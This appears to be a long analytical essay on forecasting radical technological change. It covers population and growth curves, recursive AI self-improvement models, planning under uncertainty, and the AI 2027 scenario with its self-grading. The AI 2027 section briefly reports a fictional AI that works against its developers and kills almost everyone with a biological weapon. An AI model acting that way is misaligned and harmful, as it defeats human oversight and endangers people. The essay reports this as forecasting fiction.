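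The scenario shows that such an escape is conceivable, but its numbers are extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If the robots always took two years to double, there would be about ten million of them in 2075, a millionth of the scenario's number. The author is also much less specific about people, allowing that the future might be a utopia or that nobody might be left alive. He doesn't say whether people on Earth still work in 2075.

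## Is the broad claim testable, and is there reason to believe it?

A forecaster can avoid arguments about pensions and robots by predicting only that technology and social structure will change radically. The obvious objection is that no outcome could prove this prediction wrong. If life in 2100 is much the same as now, a believer can say the change is still coming. But something large usually changes over 75 years, and a believer can count that as the predicted change.

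### Adding a date and a measure

The claim that "everything will change" is too vague to test, but a forecaster can make it testable by naming a deadline and something to measure. For example, a forecaster could predict that world output will double within five years at some point before 2100. That would require growth of about 15 per cent a year. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast for that long, so the forecaster runs a real risk of being wrong, and anyone with the statistics could check the result in 2101.

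The industrial revolution changed nearly everything about ordinary life in London, but it would have failed this test because world output never doubled in five years. The world could also pass the test without much change to anyone's life, for instance if robots on the asteroid Ceres produced the extra output. And if a superintelligence killed everyone before output had doubled, the prediction would count as false.

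A test based on the level of income may be too easy to pass. A tenfold rise in income per head between 2000 and 2100 would match the rise of the previous two centuries in about half the time, but it requires growth of only 2.3 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, roughly the United States average since 1870, income would rise about sevenfold. So ordinary growth could bring the world close to passing the test without anything Vinge would have recognised as a singularity.

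According to *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Alexander, 2024), Robin Hanson instead defines a singularity by a change in the growth rate. He means an economic shift as large as the farming or industrial revolution, which on his figures is a more than fiftyfold jump in that rate. The industrial revolution passes this test by definition. If growth rose only tenfold, from 3.5 to 35 per cent a year, the prediction would be false. Most people would still consider that a major change, because the economy would double in a little over two years.

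Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. His prediction has a date, but it concerns intelligence rather than output. If there is no superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about the date, though the broad claim could still be true. People would also have to agree on what counts as superhuman. Exceeding humans at a single task is not enough, since pocket calculators already do that at long division and nobody thinks they began the singularity.

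None of these tests measures social structure, which is half of the broad claim. A forecaster could add a condition, for example that fewer than 30 per cent of adults will work for a living in 2100, compared with roughly 60 per cent in 2000. That would cover machines doing most of the work, though a deep depression could also lower the figure. The forecaster would also have to specify whose lives count. By 2000, the industrial revolution looked complete in rich countries but unfinished in poor ones, where most people still farmed.

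Most careful forecasters would give a probability, which a single outcome can't prove wrong, but the outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gives the change a 90 per cent chance by 2100 and another gives it 30 per cent. If it hasn't happened by then, the first gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance and the second gave it 70 per cent, so the result favours the second by seven to one.

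### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

In 1960, the journal *Science* published a precise forecast by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that if world population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. But they calculated the year from 24 estimates of past population, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

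With the constants given in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the formula is

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population in billions and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half of the time left before the final date.

Von Foerster chose this kind of curve because people can talk, cooperate and share inventions, so a larger population might make life easier and grow faster. Most other animals compete for food and space, so their numbers grow more slowly as they fill their habitat. If the human growth rate is proportional to the population, the population follows the growth law in Sandberg's overview with φ equal to 2, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

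The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his students also calculated that, from the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

For the start of 2020, the formula gives 179 / (2026.87 − 2020)^0.99, or about 27 billion people. The actual population was about 7.8 billion.

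| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Writers disagree about when the formula stopped working. Alexander's *1960* (2019), an essay on long-run growth, puts the break in 1961. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts it in the late 1970s, IBTimes UK around 1993 and Yakovenko after 2000. The table explains most of the disagreement. Between 1960 and 1975, population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, while the formula implies 1.7 per cent, so 1961 is too early. Between 1975 and 2000, population grew by 1.6 per cent a year, while the formula implies 2.6 per cent. But population was already above the formula's figure in 1975, and it stayed above it until the 1990s.

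Yakovenko's date is later because he fitted a similar curve to newer data, and his curve reaches an infinite population in 2030. But it had also diverged from the actual population before 2000. With his constants, the curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, which is 40 per cent too many.

The formula was bound to fail eventually because it sets no limit on how fast people can have children. For the start of 2025, it implies population growth of about 53 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would need to have about two babies a year.

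Population stopped following the curve long before it reached that limit. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who says that growth had sped up mainly because fewer children were dying. Once child deaths were rare, reducing them further could not keep speeding up growth. People had also begun to want smaller families. Von Foerster had called for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat to hold population steady, perhaps by taxing large families. Ediev says people turned out to have one built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

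Von Foerster and his students gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way, which allowed for errors in the population estimates but not for a change in the causes of growth. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom the same newspaper quotes, thinks they mistook a temporary pattern for a timeless law. He similarly warns that progress in artificial intelligence may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

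Yakovenko's revised forecast may already have failed. He replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. But his own figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and population was still growing by about 70 million a year. At that rate, it would pass his peak by 2026.

Still, the world's population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 7.8 billion in 2020. The forecast that it would become infinite was wrong, but it would have been right to say in 1960 only that the world was in the middle of an exceptional rise in population.

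### One long curve or two jumps?

World output followed a similar path, which is the main historical evidence that growth could speed up again. In a 2019 essay he labels "very speculative", Alexander tracks how long the world economy took to double. The doubling time shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960.

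Alexander, who credits most of the good ideas to the researcher Paul Christiano, uses population to explain the trend and the break. More food allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. When rich families began to have fewer children, extra wealth no longer led to more inventors. People spent it on machines instead, but "tractors can't invent things". If artificial intelligence can do research, people will again be able to turn money into researchers, and growth could start to accelerate even if the machines aren't much smarter than people.

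Hanson divides the same history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a fairly steady rate. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began to farm, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

These two accounts give different reasons to expect another change. On Alexander's account, people became richer in the industrial revolution because the economy began to grow faster than the population could, not because total output jumped. Growth should then have kept accelerating, but it has been steady since 1960, so anyone who expects another change has to explain what could make growth accelerate again. On Hanson's account, steady growth is normal between jumps, so sixty years of it isn't evidence against a third jump, but there is also no trend leading up to one.

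The data don't clearly favour either account. In 2020, the economist David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve with random ups and downs to about 12,000 years of world output, and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. But given only the earlier history, his model would have assigned a very low probability to growth as fast as that of the industrial revolution, which counts somewhat against the view that the industrial revolution was part of a single trend.

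Yakovenko also finds a break. In his figures, population up to 1700 followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. A forecaster in 1700 with his data would have expected the explosion more than 1,100 years from now. Alexander, by contrast, says an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy could have drawn the line and seen that it pointed to the early twenty-first century.

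Alexander mostly discusses output and Yakovenko population, but this can't explain much of the difference, because income per head hardly changed before 1700. The two curves also aren't independent evidence. Nobody kept accounts of the world economy in 3000 BC, so researchers estimate early output largely by multiplying a guess about population by a guess about income. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette found that population and output both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. That agreement is less impressive if much of the output curve is population multiplied by a nearly constant income. Yakovenko also notes that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and could make each date fit by slightly changing the exponent.

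Economic growth has sped up enormously at least once since people began to farm, and having more inventors probably helped. But nobody can reliably predict the date of a singularity from the record of long-run growth.

### Which past cases should count?

A forecaster who has no reliable curve can still ask how often changes this large have happened. The answer depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we use to estimate the chance of a new one.

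The writer Freddie deBoer argues that we should hardly ever expect to live through an exceptional period. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he supposes that the human species will last about 300,000 years. A 100-year life covers 0.033 per cent of that (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33 per cent), so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours included the most important period. He adds that people have psychological reasons to overestimate the importance of their own time.

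Alexander replies that this is the right method only for events equally likely in any century, such as asteroid strikes. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when more people are alive, and about 7 per cent of all people who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions depend on how much technology and wealth already exist, so nobody could have invented a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC.

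For inventions, Alexander therefore measures time by economic growth. World output has risen from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's lifetime. Giving every doubling equal weight, he estimates that about 20 per cent of all economic progress took place in those decades. A similar calculation with productivity gives 15 per cent, which he takes as the chance that the most important advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two changes on that scale, the farming and industrial revolutions, so he doubles this to get a roughly 30 per cent chance of another in our lifetimes.

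The 20 per cent depends on when the count starts. Yakovenko puts the population in 10,000 BC at 4.5 million. If each person lived on the equivalent of $1,000 a year, world output was $4.5 billion, and it has since grown about 27,000-fold. The recent tripling is ln 3 / ln 27,000, or 11 per cent of the total growth on a log scale. If we start in AD 1 with 200 million people, it is 17 per cent. Alexander admits that such choices could change his results by a factor of two or three.

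A larger problem is that there are only two events to go on. Suppose such shifts happen at random, at a steady average rate for each unit of economic progress. If two have happened over all of history, the average number expected for that much progress could be as low as 0.24 or as high as 7.2 (the usual 95 per cent range). If a lifetime contains 15 per cent of the progress so far, the chance of at least one shift in a lifetime is then between 4 and 66 per cent. Alexander's method also assumes that the economy will grow as much in our lifetimes as it did in deBoer's.

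Using calendar time gives a far smaller number. Two events in 300,000 years is one every 1,500 centuries, or a chance of 0.07 per cent per century. But this estimate is unreliable because it assumes that such events were equally likely in any century. Farming and industry both began in the last 5 per cent of our species' existence, and under that assumption the chance of both coming so late is only 0.05², or one in 400.

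So Alexander is right that the chance isn't negligible, and deBoer's arithmetic gives no reason to dismiss the broad claim. DeBoer's point about psychology is stronger, and is a good reason to distrust the feeling that we live in a special time, but not to ignore measurements of growth. Alexander expects evidence to quickly replace his 30 per cent estimate. He gives the example that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure.

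### Reasons to expect growth to slow

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts they would then improve themselves until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, and many advocates expect much faster growth. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

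One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. American drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up the regular doubling of transistors only by enormously increasing their research effort, as each unit of effort became about eighteen times less productive. Thorstad expects research by machines to become less productive too, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers.

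He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the other tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chip factories take years to build, and computers need energy and raw materials.

Thorstad's remaining evidence is more mixed. He says that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But each extra 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the same opponent's by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, this ratio rises exponentially. Weather prediction, another of his examples, is better evidence for his view, since people care directly about how many days ahead they can trust a forecast.

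Thorstad also cites a warning by Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, that rapid growth often flattens out into an S-curve. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of its ceiling the quantity has reached. A quantity that began growing at 20 per cent a year is still growing at 19 per cent when it reaches 5 per cent of its ceiling. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in noisy data, so a steep curve can't show that growth will continue. For the same reason, Modis can't tell from the steep part alone whether the ceiling is ten times the current level or ten thousand times.

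The broad claim doesn't require growth to continue forever. Thorstad uses population as an example of acceleration that ended with a relatively modest effect, but the world's population still rose about fourteenfold between 1700 and 2023. If machines' capabilities grew that much before levelling off, that might be enough to change how people live.

Another philosopher, Alfred Nordmann, questions whether change is speeding up at all. DeBoer also mentions the view that technology has advanced more slowly since the middle of the twentieth century, and Alexander accepts that the usual productivity figures show a livelier economy then than now. Terry Bisson used his mother's life to make the same point. This is good evidence against basing the broad claim on steady acceleration up to the present, but it doesn't count for much against Hanson or Good, who expect growth to jump when something new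 makes it possible.

### Are AI systems already speeding up their own development?

If machines become skilled enough at AI research, they could be the new cause that Good described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how close this is. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any more human researchers, computer chips or other outside inputs. It uses "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities would go to infinity in a finite time.

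Their basic model is about algorithms, the methods that developers use to train AI systems. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. Each improvement in algorithms can make the next one easier or harder to find, and it can also produce more capable AI systems, which then help with the research.

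The economists express each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1,

where a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the speed of further improvement, b is their effect on AI capabilities, and c is the effect of those capabilities on the speed of improvement. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows unless companies add people or chips. If AI systems become more useful to researchers and c rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06, and progress speeds up. In this model, Thorstad's point about ideas makes a smaller, and the dispute is about whether b × c can make up for it.

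Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require AI research to become at least 15 per cent more productive for each one-point rise in AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, systems that can write and test programs largely by themselves, based on reports of how much AI tools help engineers. They conclude that the acceleration has probably not begun. But the gain has been increasing, and they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

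Both percentages are very uncertain. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms overall improve range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Moving from the lowest estimate to the highest would almost halve the 15 per cent threshold if nothing else changed, so the gap between 9 and 15 per cent could easily disappear or become much wider. The economists found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list several things that could bring an acceleration to an end, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

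One possibility is that progress speeds up only briefly. Suppose that training a system requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI researchers find a way to run one of them with a thousandth of the computing. The total falls from 100 units to just over 50. Progress is fast for a while, then nearly stops until someone improves the other process.

Measured progress may also be a poor guide to whether the feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback by a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease or the averages of 0.9 and 1.1 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also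 be very fast for other reasons, such as more spending, while the number stayed below 1.

Even a real acceleration might not transform society. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that people pay for in the rest of the economy. Machines may learn fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Better programs for training AI won't by themselves build houses or care for old people, and governments can restrict what companies do with them. Under the two-part test above, the broad claim would come true only if world output grew several times faster than it does now and far fewer people worked for a living.

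The broad claim is still a serious possibility. Large economic shifts have happened twice, and AI might restore the feedback between wealth and research that Alexander thinks broke around 1960. His 30 per cent is a reasonable starting point for the chance of a change in our lifetimes, though the range around it is wide. The evidence from AI research is a reason to go somewhat higher, since the gain from each new generation of systems is rising and is already of the same order of magnitude as the estimated threshold. It isn't yet a reason to be confident, because anyone who extends that rise in a straight line assumes, as von Foerster did, that nothing important about its causes will change.

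## What use is a forecast that lacks details, or one whose details will be wrong?

Suppose a government accepts that there is a 30 per cent chance of radical change within our lifetimes. Ministers still have to decide what children should learn, where to build roads and how to pay for pensions. Such a broad forecast doesn't answer these questions, so it may seem to guide no action. Bostrom made a similar point against people who think the future is strictly unknowable, but the objection also applies to people who think only the details are unknowable.

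People who study the long-term future sometimes raise the objection by asking what someone in 1500 could have done to make the industrial revolution go well, even with strong reasons to expect it. The question is easier to answer for someone in 1750, when the change was about to begin, but it is still hard to name an action that would foreseeably have made life better in 2000.

In 1800, guesses based on the new machines could easily go wrong. Someone who saw a steam engine might have expected horses to have less work soon. But railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and Britain had far more horses in 1900 than in 1800. Someone who cared about farm animals in 1800 could not have campaigned against factory farms, because nobody had imagined them or discovered the vitamins and antibiotics that later made them practical.

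A better answer is that someone in 1750 could have campaigned against slavery, as some Quakers were starting to do. Cotton mills later made slavery more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. The Quakers opposed slavery because it was cruel, not because they foresaw the mills, and ending it would have been worthwhile even if industry had never developed. The broad claim would have given them a reason to hurry, because an institution that exists when an economy starts to grow quickly can grow with it.

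We chose this example with hindsight, and nobody knows whether an earlier campaign would have succeeded. But the Quakers could choose their cause without hindsight because its aim was worth pursuing in many possible futures.

### Preparing for the forecast to fail

Military planners have a similar problem, because they buy equipment that soldiers will use for decades in wars nobody has foreseen. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that planners should assume their long-term forecasts will probably be wrong. He gives the example of armoured vehicles designed for fighting the Soviet Union. Soldiers ended up using them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the greatest danger was often a bomb buried in the road.

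Danzig favours better forecasting but doesn't expect it to solve the problem, partly because a good forecast makes people want a more detailed one. If analysts tell a national security adviser that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon, she will ask when, how many and how reliable. Someone who makes the broad claim can expect similar questions.

His remedies reduce how much anyone has to predict. Planners can shorten the time between ordering a vehicle and using it, and put off choices such as its software until they know more. They can buy equipment that crews can adapt, or build some of it to last only a few years. They can also fund several competing designs. The Pentagon's research agency funded a way to make a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, so that nobody had to predict which virus would appear.

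Another method is to compare how each measure would perform in several futures. The scores below, out of 100, are invented. A measure's regret in a given future is the best score in that column minus the measure's own score.

| | Little changes | Machines do most office work | Machines do nearly all work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Retrain office workers for manual trades | 40 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
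| Pay everyone a large income now | 20 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Insure everyone against losing their earnings | 60 | 75 | 60 | 30 |

Insurance isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but it never does very badly. A minister who was 90 per cent sure of the middle future, and thought the other two equally likely, should retrain office workers, since that would score 83.5 on average and insurance 73.5. If she thought all three were equally likely, insurance would be best, with an average of 65. So the case for insurance gets stronger as she becomes less confident. She can make this choice without knowing which jobs will disappear first or how people will spend their days.

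But the table includes only futures that somebody has thought of. Danzig quotes analysts at the RAND Corporation who call any small set of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". They instead used software to generate up to millions of scenarios, though a programmer still has to choose what varies between them. Some scores also depend on details about life after the change. For example, insurance gets 60 in the last column only if the insurer can still collect enough money to pay almost everyone.

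A planner can also wait and watch for early signs, but the signs may not appear in time. Danzig cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who found that bond prices hardly fell in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Investors had a lot of money at stake, and people had discussed a European war for decades, but most investors didn't see that one was about to begin.

Even a clear sign doesn't help if nobody acts on it. All the main kinds of roadside bomb had appeared in Iraq by 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Some officers worried that the vehicles would tip over, and military leaders hoped the wars would be short. A government can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what it will do when a particular sign appears.

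### A century in a decade

Waiting is riskier if change is much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine a century of technological progress in ten years. If the century after 1925 had passed that quickly, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would have lasted about eight months. A parliament elected for five years would have faced fifty years' worth of inventions.

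Forethought's short summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the mental work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. It predicts a century's progress in a decade once AI can take over much of the work of human researchers, even if AI systems don't improve themselves and companies soon stop adding computing power. The speed-up would be uneven, because AI could make research faster without making voters, courts or diplomats think any faster.

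This broad claim includes a speed, which is its least certain part. The bottlenecks that Thorstad expects could stretch the decade to thirty or forty years. Most of the preparations would still be useful, because the same problems would arrive, only later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call these problems grand challenges. The challenges include new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who use AI to stay in power, races to claim resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. Several would require decisions that are hard to reverse, so Danzig's advice to delay decisions could be dangerous. While one government waits for more information, another could claim resources in space or build a new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the idea that people can leave all of these problems to more capable future AI systems.

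The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an example of deciding early. More than two years before anyone walked on the Moon, governments agreed that no country could claim it as territory. They didn't have to predict who would get there first or what they would find. But the treaty doesn't clearly settle whether a company may keep what it mines there, and countries still disagree about that.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests another way to plan: imagine a future we would be very happy with, then work backwards to the ways we could miss it. For example, someone who wants people to keep choosing their own governments can ask what would let a small group take permanent control, and try to prevent that without knowing when it might happen or what else people will have invented by then.

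### A story its authors expect to be wrong

Other forecasters think details are useful even when most of them will be wrong. The best-known recent example of such a forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

In their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of these systems in early 2027, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has superintelligence. Its staff find signs that their AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on, and in 2030 the machines kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it pauses long enough to build systems that obey the committee, and prosperity follows.

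On its website, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls its attempt at prediction "an impossible task". It compares the task to predicting a third world war, but considers it worth attempting for the same reason that armies hold war games. The project ran about 25 exercises in which people acted out parts of the story, and more than 100 people commented on the story.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explains the reasons for writing a detailed scenario in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Critics can point to the step where they disagree, whereas it is hard to argue with a vague warning that AI might take over. More people will read a story, and they may take the danger more seriously. The authors also learned from trying to write a happy ending in which solving the technical problems took much longer than a few months. After a long time, they still could not find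 one that seemed realistic, because it required too much cooperation between rival governments.

Lifland also explains why they didn't just write down the most likely event at each point. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A forecaster who always chooses the likelier outcome will write a three-year story with no extraordinary events, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. The story would therefore probably be calmer than the real future. Adding a particular surprise makes it more realistic, even though that surprise will probably not happen.

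The authors never thought the whole story of *AI 2027* was likely. Lifland remembers giving a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent that the machines would develop the particular goals they have in the story, and he puts the chance that hostile AI would kill everyone at under half. By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by 2028, although he and his co-authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, reports that they also say everything after 2026 is more uncertain.

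### How the authors graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimates that progress on the things the group could measure had so far been about 65 per cent as fast as in its story. The group had predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. The group judged that most of its predictions without numbers were on schedule, though it admits that some were easy.

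The 65 per cent is a speed, so we can't compare it with Asimov's 44 per cent, which is the share of predictions that came true. Calculating it also requires assuming that the world is following the route in the story, only more slowly. At that speed, the rapid rise to superintelligence that takes up 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The forecasters thought it would start and finish somewhat later, because they expected companies to struggle to add chips and staff as quickly as before.

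The result depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within each subject first. A plain average of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. They also compared progress in the length of programming task that AI can reliably complete with two baselines. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical path from their forecasting model, but only 66 per cent as fast as the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error.

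In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75. Progress had not necessarily sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, where they had done badly. They had also expected China's government to bring its AI companies together in a national project by the middle of 2026, but as far as they could tell it had not. Their biggest numerical error was about the level of public attention to AI.

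The group gave itself these marks, and self-grading can be generous. Kurzweil gave himself 86 per cent, while volunteers gave him half that or less. But the group published its calculations and reported several failures. Outside forecasters made some of the same mistakes. In a survey the group cites, they predicted that the best score on the bug-fixing test would be 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

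The authors use the story as a measuring stick. They write down a path, wait, check how fast the world is moving along it and adjust their dates. In August they added a simpler sign to watch, how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If u is that number, they assume that u − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that u is 2 now, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that AI will be able to replace human programmers when u reaches 20. The time left in months is then

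5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)),

or about 21. But nobody knows u very precisely. A study by METR put it at 1.2 or less, which would mean at least 33 months, though METR thinks its figure is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic put it at 4, which would mean 13 months, but the employees probably overestimated their own gains.

### An earlier forecast

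Kokotajlo had made this kind of forecast before, in a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the next five years of AI year by year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right. He did get some dates wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI matched strong human players at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

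That verdict comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. People also paid attention to the post because it had done well, and nobody has scored all the similar posts from 2021. Even so, the post has a date on it, and it is good evidence that a well-informed person could describe several years of AI progress in some detail. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story until machines could do everything people can, and beyond, but he says in his introduction to *AI 2027* that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

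### What the critics say

The experiments on Linda and the invasion of Poland suggest that readers may believe a vivid forecast like AI 2027 more than they should. AI 2027 has two endings, partly so that readers wouldn't think its authors were sure of either. But its title includes a year, and Lifland says that many readers focused on the date more than the team had expected. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median estimate.

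The AI Futures Project tried to encourage disagreement by offering $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds about something important. Outside critics found mistakes in the forecast behind the dates, and the authors corrected some. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote. A reader who has seen only one detailed story may find it hard to imagine any other.

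Some critics did publish their own expectations. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, calls the assumptions behind a superhuman programmer in March 2027 too aggressive. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that nothing "particularly scary" will have happened. The prediction about self-improvement should be easier to check, because people can argue for years about what counts as scary.

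The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades rearranging buildings and jobs around it. They expect AI to have large effects too, but think companies, regulators and professions will adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend policies that would help society cope with surprises, which is close to Danzig's advice.

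Part of this argument doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, because its most important changes happen inside one company. OpenBrain can use its systems for its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI research can speed up greatly while the rest of the economy is still adapting, and whether superhuman machines could then get round the usual obstacles.

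Events in 2025 don't settle this. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI assistants that use a computer for their owner would struggle to become popular that year, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected that too. One version of slow progress does look less likely now. In a scenario from Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, firms adopt AI gradually and disappointed investors stop paying for huge new training facilities. OpenAI's revenue and its rise in value from $300 billion to $500 billion during 2025 are evidence against that loss of funding, but not against slow adoption.

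### The years before and the years after

All the predictions that the AI Futures Project has graded concern the years before superintelligence. They are about test scores, revenue, chips, programmers and the behaviour of governments, all of which existed when the forecast was made. Even if every prediction proved correct, we would learn little about whether the same forecasters could describe 2040.

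AI 2027 becomes vaguer once superintelligence arrives. It follows OpenBrain almost month by month through 2027 but covers the next few years much more quickly. In the happier ending, rockets take off and "a new age dawns", but the scenario doesn't describe the jobs or politics of anyone aboard. When Lifland was asked on AXRP how likely it was that there would be just one AI instead of many, he wondered how different the two futures would be and said he didn't have a very strong view.

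Details about the earlier years can be useful even when they are somewhat wrong. A company that reads about the theft of OpenBrain's system can improve its own security, and the work will be worthwhile even if the thieves come in 2029 instead of 2027, or from a criminal gang instead of China. Details about the later years inform fewer decisions that people can make now, but they can still affect what people aim for. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Lifland had described beforehand as partly a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes governments acting as the project hopes they will. If governments act differently, that part of the scenario will be wrong, but it could still have been good advice.
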